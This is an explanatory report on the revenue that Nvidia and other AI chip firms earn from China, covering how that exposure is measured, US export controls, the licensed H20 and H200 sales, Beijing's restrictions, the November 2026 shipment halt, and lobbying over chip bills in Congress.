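# AI and Chip Firms That Earn Revenue From Strategic Rivals

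## What revenue exposure is and how it can shape a firm

Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or supply the chips, machines and software behind it, earn part of their income in countries that their own governments regard as strategic rivals, meaning long-term security competitors. Most of this income comes from sales by American and allied firms to China. Nvidia, the American designer of the processors on which most AI developers train and run their models, has sold there for years. So have its competitor AMD; ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon; Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools; and Cadence, an American supplier of chip-design software. Microsoft has had cloud customers and a research laboratory in China. In the other direction, some Chinese developers of AI models earn money abroad.

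Governments care about these sales because the same chips can have civilian and military uses. A firm with many Chinese customers has a financial interest in the rules its own government writes for security reasons, so it may resist those rules or apply them loosely. These commercial ties may also give companies and officials on both sides a reason to keep talking, including about the risks of AI.

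Revenue exposure is the share of a firm's sales, or of its expected growth, that depends on customers in a given country. The two can differ sharply. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, an older generation of AI processor, to China under US licences. It then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, as Betz (2026) reported on 18 November in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. By that forecast, Nvidia has no exposure to China through data-centre sales, but it may still care a good deal about a market it hopes to regain.

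### Why exposure is hard to measure

A sale of AI chips can involve several countries. The seller may send the invoice to an office in one country and the chips to a warehouse in another. The buyer may have its headquarters in a third, and the people who use the chips may be somewhere else. How much a firm sells to China therefore depends on which of these locations is counted.

Singapore is the best-known example. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of revenue from customers with a billing address in Singapore. That was 18.1% of its total, according to figures compiled by the data site Voronoi (2025), while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. The gap drew attention in early 2025 amid suspicion that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had obtained chips through the country. According to Fortune (2025), Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister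 for trade and industry, told lawmakers that Nvidia had attributed 22% of its sales to Singapore in the three months to October 2024 but had physically delivered less than 1% there, mostly for large enterprises and the government. He said that international companies commonly centralise their billing in a regional hub, and he described his account of where the goods had gone as based on checks "so far".

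Nvidia gave the same explanation. Singapore accounted for 22% of its revenue in the quarter to 27 July 2025, but the company's filing, quoted by Wccftech, said its products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". According to *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a commentary on the filing, Nvidia added that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. This is fairly strong evidence against treating the Singapore figure as hidden Chinese revenue. However, it covers only one product category in one quarter, and it identifies the customers rather than the chips' end users.

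Later in 2025 Nvidia began sorting its revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by billing address, and it restated earlier years on the new basis. For the same fiscal 2025 sales, China (including Hong Kong) accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13.1% of revenue, by billing address. By headquarters, it accounted for $25.0 billion, or 19.2%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the annual report for fiscal 2026.

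Comparing the two versions shows that companies headquartered in China had at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia products billed outside China. They bought $25.0 billion in total, and at most $17.1 billion of that can have gone through Chinese billing addresses. The restatement also cut the revenue attributed to places other than the United States, Taiwan and China, such as Singapore, from about $31.6 billion to $4.4 billion. Of the roughly $27 billion reassigned, about $16 billion went to the United States, $8 billion to China and $3 billion to Taiwan. Most of the revenue billed through third countries therefore came from American customers, as Nvidia maintained, but a substantial minority came from Chinese ones. This does not imply wrongdoing, because a Chinese company can lawfully buy many products for use outside China, and many Nvidia products need no licence.

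The following table sets out Nvidia's exposure on each basis for which it has published figures.

| Period | What counts as China | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 26 January 2025 | Customer's billing address | $17.1bn of $130.5bn | 13.1% |
| Year to 26 January 2025 | Customer's headquarters | $25.0bn of $130.5bn | 19.2% |
| Year to 25 January 2026 | Customer's headquarters | $19.7bn of $215.9bn | 9.1% |
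| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Direct customer's headquarters | $7.9bn of $96.2bn | 8.2% |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Hopper data-centre products shipped to China | Under $0.9bn of $89.0bn in data-centre revenue | Under 1% |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips sold to China | $2.4bn of $115.8bn | 2.1% |

The two rows for the July 2026 quarter show that Nvidia attributed $7.9 billion to direct customers with headquarters in China, while Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. At least $7 billion therefore came from something other than those shipments. Some of it was presumably gaming and workstation hardware, but Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres was only $7.2 billion, and Chinese buyers can hardly have accounted for nearly all of that. Although Nvidia does not break down the $7.9 billion, the rest probably includes data-centre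 equipment other than Hopper chips, or equipment that Chinese companies bought for sites abroad or for resale to foreign customers.

Sorting by headquarters can also mislead, because it considers only the first buyer. Suppose a Chinese internet company rents computing time in a Malaysian data centre. The data centre's owner, a Singaporean cloud company, bought its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, which bought the chips from Nvidia. Nvidia would record a Taiwanese sale, although the demand came from China. The reverse can also happen. If a Chinese computer maker built Nvidia chips into servers for a European bank, Nvidia would record a Chinese sale. Nvidia acknowledges the problem for Taiwan, whose companies bought $42.3 billion of its products in fiscal 2026. It estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe,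 but does not say in the same note where the other 24% went.

### How export controls work

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for commercial products, including AI chips. BIS decides case by case whether to grant this permission, called a licence, and can attach conditions to it. For example, Nvidia's recent licences for the H200, a Hopper chip, required an inspection in the United States before each shipment.

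Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of controlled products and sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. The controls also apply after a product's first sale, both to resale from one foreign country to another ("reexport") and to transfers within a country. The foreign direct product rule can extend them to goods made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

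For AI chips the central measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used**

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so a manufacturer could make a chip look weaker or stronger by choosing which speed to quote. Multiplying the speed by the bit length largely removes this effect. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000 in both cases. The H200 comes close to these figures. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. In October 2023, BIS set the main threshold for a single chip at 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia designed a weaker Hopper chip, the H20, to stay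 below these limits.

BIS has expanded these controls in steps since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the latest expansion, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At 16,000 TPP per chip, a data centre exceeds that total with 751 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there might divert them, but it exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters.

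Like Nvidia's accounts, the law has moved from addresses to headquarters, but it has gone further. In the Malaysian example above, the accounts attribute the revenue to the Taiwanese manufacturer, while the new rule also takes into account the Chinese company that rents the chips. A firm's reported revenue from China is therefore a poor guide to how much of its business the rule affects.

### Four ways exposure could act on a firm

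The most visible effect would be on lobbying. A firm that earns money in a market has reason to spend some of it on keeping that market open. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, of 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that margin, $2.4 billion of sales to China would bring in about $1.8 billion of gross profit in three months. The actual profit was probably lower, because the licensed H200s carried a 25% US tariff that Nvidia had said in its July-quarter report it could not pass on to customers. Even so, a small percentage of a very large company's revenue can justify a lobbying effort that most firms could not afford. Much of this lobbying is open and routine. For example, BIS is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the computing threshold as a key issue for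 companies to raise.

A second possibility is that the firm looks less hard at suspicious buyers. The concern here is diversion: the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country for which it was not authorised. Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have analysed such decisions by comparing the gain from an offence with its expected cost. Let *m* be the profit on a sale, *p* the probability that the authorities detect a violation, and *F* the penalty if they do. A firm that cares only about money will refuse an illegal sale when

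**p × F > m**

For a $100 million order at Nvidia's margin of 74.8%, *m* is $74.8 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $748 million to deter the sale. The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, here $200 million. If that fine were the only penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 37% to deter the sale.

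In practice a seller seldom knows that a buyer is dishonest. It has a suspicion and must decide whether to investigate. Let *q* be the probability that the buyer intends to divert the chips and *c* the cost of finding out. A firm that sells without checking can expect to earn *m* − *qpF*. A firm that checks first, and sells only to honest buyers, can expect (1 − *q*)*m* − *c*. Checking is the better choice when

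**q × (p × F − m) > c**

This version shows how weak enforcement can discourage firms from asking questions. If the expected penalty *pF* is smaller than the profit, the left side is negative, and an investigation isn't worth its cost however suspicious the firm is. If the expected penalty on the $100 million order is $100 million and the firm sees a 20% chance of diversion, it should be willing to spend about $5 million on checks. US export law tries to deter deliberate ignorance by defining "knowledge" to include awareness that a circumstance is highly probable. The authorities may infer such awareness from a firm's wilful avoidance of the facts.

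The condition is a simplification, and some of the factors it omits make firms more careful. BIS can take away a company's right to export, which would cost a global supplier far more than any fine, and individual executives may face criminal charges. Many firms also obey the law without calculating whether a violation would be profitable. The gain from a doubtful sale may also be smaller than its margin. Nvidia reported supply constraints in mid-2026, and a firm that can sell every chip it makes loses little by turning one buyer away, because another will buy the chips. The temptation is greater when stock has few alternative buyers. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 inventory and purchase commitments in the first half of its fiscal 2027.

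Exposure affects the calculation mainly through *m*. The profit at stake includes both the current sale and any later orders the firm might lose by refusing it. Those later orders are worth most in a market the firm depends on.

The third effect would be pressure from the rival state. A government that controls access to a large market can threaten to close it unless the firm makes concessions, such as changing a product or lobbying its own government for looser rules. The threat is likely to work if the firm would lose more from exclusion than from conceding, and if the government can do without the product. China can clearly close its market, since Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s for which it held American licences. That does not by itself show coercion, because a government may also block imports to help its own chipmakers. Evidence of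 coercion would have to include a demand and a firm that changed its conduct in response. The threat may also weaken once a company has written off the market and has little left to lose there, although the government can then offer readmission instead.

The fourth effect is that information can pass between a firm and people in the countries where it does business. Firms tend to hire engineers there, support customers, work with local partners and sometimes run research laboratories. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. The exchange may be harmful, as when know-how with military value leaks out, or useful, as when researchers in two countries learn how the other side tests its models for dangerous behaviour. Revenue is a poor measure of how much information is exchanged. One company may earn almost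 nothing in a country but employ hundreds of researchers there, while another may sell billions of dollars' worth of hardware through distributors and have few local staff.

### Separating exposure from other motives

Protecting revenue is an obvious reason for a firm with Chinese customers to oppose an export rule, but there are others. Its executives may sincerely believe that the controls will fail, for instance because they push Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers. Or the firm may dislike regulation of any kind. Any of these motives can lead to the same public statement, so it is hard to infer the firm's motive from the statement alone.

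One way to test whether revenue exposure shapes a firm's position is to compare firms. If it does, companies with more revenue at stake should oppose a given rule more strongly than similar companies with less. The rule has to affect the firms in otherwise similar ways, since a company may object to paperwork even if it sells nothing in China. Exposure also has to be measured the same way for each firm. Nvidia's exposure in fiscal 2025 was either 13% or 19% depending on the method, a difference large enough to change how firms rank. Support for controls needs the same scrutiny as opposition, because a firm with Chinese competitors and no Chinese customers may profit from restrictions. In that case, its support is weak evidence of conviction.

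Another approach is to follow a single firm as its exposure changes, preferably for reasons outside its control, such as a government opening or closing the market. Its leaders' general outlook will usually change more slowly than its sales, so a sudden shift in the firm's position suggests that revenue is the reason. Nvidia looks like a suitable case, but the fall in China's share of its revenue overstates how much its stake there shrank. The share, based on customers' headquarters, fell from 19% in fiscal 2025 to 9% in fiscal 2026, while the amount fell by only 21%, from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion. Total revenue rose by 65% over the same period, so the share would have fallen to about 11% even if sales to China had stayed at $25.0 billion.

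Expected growth further complicates the prediction. A firm that has just lost a market may lobby harder than before if it hopes to return, or go quiet if it has given up. Either response is compatible with a financial motive, so the test means little unless the analyst decides beforehand which one to expect. Company forecasts help only somewhat. In November 2026, Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the coming quarter, which is hardly evidence about its hopes for the next five years.

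The rival explanations can also be tested. A firm that simply dislikes regulation can be expected to fight rules unrelated to China about as hard as rules that affect its business there. A firm that acts from belief can be expected to have made the same argument before it had Chinese sales to protect, and to keep making it when doing so costs money. These tests are less reliable when motives are mixed, as they often are, because people who profit from a policy may come to believe in it sincerely.

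Compliance is harder to study than lobbying. The natural test would be whether a firm screens questionable buyers less carefully in markets it depends on than in others. But outsiders rarely see the screening, and they learn only about diversion that someone detects. A short list of known cases could mean that a firm is careful or that its customers hide diversion well.

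## Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China

Nvidia's data-centre business in China has changed size several times since 2022, usually because the US or Chinese government changed its rules. The United States limited which chips Nvidia could sell there without a licence, and Nvidia designed weaker ones to stay within the limits. In 2025 Washington began licensing sales in exchange for part of the proceeds. Around the same time, Beijing began discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping chips under its US licences.

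### Chips designed around the rules

In October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for an AI chip bound for China if the chip met two conditions at once. Its processing performance had to be at least 4,800, by the measure that BIS now calls TPP, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, at the time Nvidia's main chip for training AI models, met both. By Nvidia's specifications it has a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

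**A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP**

The A100 was therefore 4% over the performance threshold and exactly on the threshold for link speed. Nvidia could have slowed the processor slightly for China, but it instead reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800, which needed no licence. In 2023 it did the same with the A100's successor, the H100, whose TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold. The version for China, the H800, had the same TPP and slower links.

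Slower links matter most when developers train a large model. They split the work across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step and sit idle if the data arrive late. Skilled programmers can reduce this idle time by having chips compute while data are in transit. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used such methods to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so a capable buyer could partly overcome the restriction.

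BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 needed one. To stop companies from dividing a powerful processor into several small ones, BIS also set lower TPP thresholds for chips with high performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). A data-centre chip came under the controls at a TPP of 2,400 if its density was at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 if its density was at least 3.2.

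Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has an area of about 814 square millimetres and performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

**H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP**

**Density: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9**

The H20's performance was less than half the main threshold. It was also 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold and slightly under the density limit of 3.2. Figures this close to the limits leave little doubt that Nvidia designed the chip to fit the rule. This was legal, and companies can hardly plan their products without knowing the limits. But it meant that each rule restrained only the features BIS chose to measure.

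BIS's 2023 rules did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters when a chip runs a trained model, because the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory for each fragment of text it generates. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second, while the H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second and can do so about 48 times. The H20 can therefore generate text faster for a single user, although it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the model then serves all of them and processing power becomes the limit.

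The table compares the chips, using Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of each.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | US position on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence required from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence required from 2022 |
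| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence required; case-by-case review from January 2026 |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue grew through all these changes. In fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, customers with billing addresses in China brought in $5.79 billion, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. That was about 21% of the company's revenue. Nvidia later counted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and on that basis it reported $12.3 billion for fiscal 2024 and $25.0 billion for fiscal 2025, or 20% and 19% of the total. Sales to Chinese companies doubled in the first full year after BIS restricted the A800 and H800, about as fast as sales elsewhere grew. These totals include gaming hardware and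 equipment for use outside China, so they do not measure H20 sales. Still, they do not show that the controls of 2022 and 2023 reduced Nvidia's dependence on Chinese customers.

### The H20 licence requirement and the 15% arrangement

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 27 April, or 10.4% of its revenue for the period.

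Nvidia also had a large stock of H20s and commitments to buy more. It orders chips from its manufacturers months in advance, and few customers outside China wanted a processor that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 inventory and purchase obligations, almost as much as its H20 sales that quarter. According to Nvidia, the charge was the main reason its gross margin for the quarter was only 60.5%, against 74.9% a year later. On revenue of $44.1 billion, the charge reduced the margin by about ten percentage points.

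In the following quarter, H20 sales fell by $4 billion and Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell by 1%, according to The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall*. The company's total revenue still rose, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Losing most of its H20 sales, which had made up a tenth of its revenue, slowed Nvidia's growth for one quarter.

The US government reversed its policy in the summer of 2025 and granted licences for some H20 sales that August. President Donald Trump said that the United States would receive 15% of the revenue. This condition was unusual because paying the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a foreign military. Critics argued that the payment amounted to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring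 it.

The licences brought in little money. By November 2025 they had generated only about $50 million, in a quarter when all Hopper chips earned roughly $2 billion, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, which also mentions Chinese restrictions and geopolitical difficulties. Nvidia later put H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million. Fifteen per cent of that is $9 million, far less than the $4.5 billion charge. Most customers had not resumed buying, even though the US had allowed sales again.

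### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, some weeks earlier, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for access to the market.

The decision did much more than restore the position before April 2025. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is 6.7 times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 threshold. It also has faster memory. Nvidia had designed its earlier chips for China to avoid needing a licence, but it sold the H200 worldwide and could offer it to China only because the government had changed its licensing policy.

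BIS put the change into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China, but would now consider them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, exceeds both, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of 8,000 gigabytes per second. For each product, BIS also capped the computing power a company could send to China at half of what it supplied to customers in the United States. Sellers had to show that Chinese orders would not cause shortages for American buyers, and had to have the chips tested in the United States.

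The testing requirement made the 25% charge possible. Nvidia's contract manufacturer, TSMC, makes the H200 in Taiwan and could otherwise ship it directly to China, but the licences required the chips to go to the United States for testing first. On arrival they became imports, so the government could collect a tariff on them before Nvidia sent them on. An import tariff avoids, at least in form, the constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement.

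The tariff was also a heavier burden. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and a 25% tariff on their full selling price would have come to $600 million. The actual sum may have been lower, since customs value can differ from the price the final customer pays. At Nvidia's average gross margin, $100 of sales leaves about $75 after direct costs. A $25 tariff that Nvidia could not pass on would cut this to about $50. The sales would still be very profitable by most manufacturers' standards, but Nvidia could earn more elsewhere as long as it had other buyers for the same production capacity.

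Sales began slowly. The first licences came in February 2026 and allowed what Nvidia called "small amounts" for specific customers. In its report for the quarter to 26 April, the company said it had earned nothing from the programme and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Ten buyers were eventually approved, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story on the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan.

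The next table shows Nvidia's quarterly sales of Hopper data-centre products to China. The figure for January 2026 is the $60 million in total licensed H20 revenue minus the $50 million earned by October 2025.

| Quarter ended | Hopper data-centre sales to China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6bn, before and around the licence requirement | 10.4% |
| 27 July 2025 | None under licence | – |
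| 26 October 2025 | About $50m | 0.1% |
| 25 January 2026 | About $10m | Under 0.1% |
| 26 April 2026 | None | 0% |
| 26 July 2026 | Under $0.9bn | Under 1% |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4bn | 2.1% |

Between August 2025 and October 2026, licensed sales of the H20 and H200 totalled less than $3.4 billion. Nvidia had sold more than that in the quarter to April 2025 alone, with a much weaker chip. The 15% and 25% arrangements drew much political attention but never restored the business Nvidia had before the licence requirement.

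Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers held up better, at $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Hopper sales to China made up about $4.7 billion of this. The remaining $15 billion or so came from other products or from equipment that Chinese companies bought for use elsewhere. The licensed sales are therefore probably not the largest part of Nvidia's exposure to China, though they are the most closely watched.

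### Beijing's restrictions

China had its own reasons to limit the trade. Its government wants to replace American chips with domestic ones, and large Nvidia sales take orders from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which need customers while their products are still inferior. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Officials had already summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20.

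Nvidia also faces an antitrust case in China over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of networking equipment. Because both companies sold in China, Nvidia needed approval from the Chinese competition regulator, which granted it on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. According to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's annual report, the regulator's preliminary view is that Nvidia violated the terms of the approval by selling weaker products in China to comply with US export controls. The company could face fines and restrictions on its business.

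If that view stands, Nvidia cannot fully satisfy both governments, because US law forbids it to sell China its best chips without a licence and the Chinese regulator objects to the weaker substitutes. Only looser US controls would fully resolve the conflict, so the case gives Nvidia another reason to ask for them. A rival state might use similar pressure to turn a foreign company into an advocate, but Nvidia wanted looser controls long before the finding, and no public evidence shows that the case changed what it asked for. Beijing's conduct on the H200 also fits poorly with such a strategy, since a government that wanted Nvidia to obtain better chips for China would presumably have welcomed them when they arrived.

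Beijing let in only a few H200s. Reuters reported in early November 2026 that around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the city is a separate customs territory, so a chip can arrive there with a valid US licence and still need permission to enter the mainland. Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months, according to Ya Libnan.

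The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company's H200 sales to China up to 25 October came to less than $3.3 billion. For 600,000 chips, that would be under $5,500 each, and an H200 costs several times as much. The reported deliveries fit the accounts better. If all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each, the average price would be under $33,000, which is plausible. Unless the estimate is much too high, Nvidia had probably not yet reported most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales. Neither the accounts nor the Reuters story makes clear who owned those chips or who would bear the loss if they never crossed the border.

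Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing puts creating a market for Chinese chipmakers ahead of access to Nvidia's better chips. This is the most straightforward explanation of Beijing's policy, and the limited deliveries are consistent with it. Ten thousand H200s are enough for a leading company to do serious development work, and they leave the rest of its demand open to domestic suppliers. Beijing may also have wanted to be able to release the chips in Hong Kong quickly if Chinese companies fell too far behind.

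### The November 2026 halt

Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November 2026, on its first earnings call after Huang's resignation. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was permanent. Nvidia had earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips in the quarter, which was 2.1% of its $115.8 billion revenue and 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue.

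Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its November forecast, but that means little by itself, because it had done so before. In May 2026 it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the coming quarter, then sold some H200s there. In August it again assumed none and forecast total revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%. Revenue was $7.8 billion above the midpoint, and China contributed $2.4 billion, almost a third of the difference. The forecasts reflected uncertainty about whether sales would go through, and were a poor guide to whether Nvidia was trying to make them. The new information in November was Kress's statement that shipments had stopped.

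Beijing's import restrictions are the most likely cause. With so many chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. The timing also fits, since the chips had piled up before Huang resigned and before the US government issued new export rules on 16 November. However, in its July-quarter report Nvidia had blamed Chinese restrictions for lost H200 sales, and it is unclear why Kress would have declined to do so again.

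The company may also have become more cautious about the politics of selling to China. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security risks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Technopolis News concludes that Nvidia chose to leave a market that Huang had spent years defending, and that it would rather lose billions than test Washington's patience. Kress did not go that far. The Technopolis article also notes that China had already been refusing most deliveries. If so, Nvidia gave up much less than its sales in the previous quarter suggest.

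Whatever the reason, Nvidia could afford to stop its licensed Hopper sales. On the same call, it raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $293.6 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's revenue will be about $409 billion, and five more points of growth would add about $20 billion. Licensed Hopper sales at the October quarter's rate would bring in $9.6 billion a year. If the outlook refers to total revenue, Nvidia raised its expectations by about twice what it stood to lose.

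Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Nvidia had not announced any resumption of shipments by 25 November. A day after his return, the state-backed Global Times warned readers not to take it as a sign that Washington would ease its restrictions, and urged China to become more self-reliant in semiconductors, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

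### How much a small market share can be worth

Licensed sales to China made up only 2.1% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter, but both governments limited those sales. The share is therefore a poor guide to what Nvidia might sell without restrictions. In August 2025 Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year for Nvidia, if it could offer competitive products, and expected it to grow by about 50% a year. He was arguing for access at the time, so he had an interest in giving a high estimate.

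Nvidia's past sales provide a rough check on Huang's estimate. In the quarter to April 2025, Hopper products for China made up 10.4% of revenue. The same share of the October 2026 quarter would be $12.1 billion, five times what Nvidia actually sold, and about $48 billion over a year. This is close to Huang's estimate, but it is probably too high. Chinese companies may have rushed to buy H20s in early 2025 because they expected new restrictions, and Chinese chips have since improved. Some Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and would need fewer of them if they could buy freely at home, so part of the new revenue would replace existing sales.

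Even a small chance of recovering a market this large would justify considerable effort. At Nvidia's average margin, $48 billion of annual sales would produce about $36 billion of gross profit, or $24 billion if the company had to absorb a 25% tariff on the full price. A lobbying campaign that raised the probability of regaining the market by one percentage point would therefore have an expected gain of $240 million to $360 million a year. This estimate would be much the same whether current sales were $2.4 billion a quarter or zero.

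Nvidia may also see a risk to its sales outside China. Programmers usually write AI software for particular hardware, and Chinese developers have released many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. If they design these models for Huawei's chips, customers in other countries may find Huawei's hardware more attractive. Nvidia told investors in general terms that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deployed it on competitors' platforms. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", an argument that also suits Nvidia's commercial interest.

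Nvidia needs both governments to agree before it can sell chips in China, so it has much less to gain from looser US controls while Beijing is turning its chips away. If the chance that Washington permits large sales is 50% and the chance that Beijing accepts them is 10%, the chance of both is 5%, assuming the two decisions are independent. Raising Washington's figure to 60% would add only one percentage point. If Beijing were certain to accept, the same change would add ten. The two decisions may also affect each other. Beijing could accept more chips if it came to trust that Washington would not cut off the supply again, but the repeated reversals since 2022 have given it little reason to do so.

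## Nvidia's lobbying against chip bills in Congress

Nvidia's licences for China came from the Trump administration, which could grant or withdraw them without asking Congress. Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to remove that discretion by writing limits into law, and Nvidia has opposed them. The two main contests were over the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often try to attach other measures to it.

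The way Congress writes the bill gives opponents a good chance to stop such measures quietly. Each chamber prepares its own version, and a small group of leaders and committee chairs then negotiates a common text, largely in private. They seldom include a provision on export controls without the consent of the chairs of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which oversee the subject. A company that persuades a few of these people can defeat a measure that one chamber has passed, without any member having to vote against it in public.

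### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act. It would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). The Senate included the measure in the National Defense Authorization Act it passed that October.

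Under the requirement, a company applying for an export licence would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy the chips first, that it had no backlog of American orders, and that the export would not create one. Supporters argued that this would relieve shortages at home and help American companies innovate, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

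Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips of one type in a quarter, and Chinese companies want 20,000 of them. If American customers order 70,000, Nvidia can fill every order. If they order 95,000, only 5,000 are left for China. The bill would therefore have limited Chinese sales only when supply was tight, and would hardly have affected a chip like the H20, which few American customers wanted.

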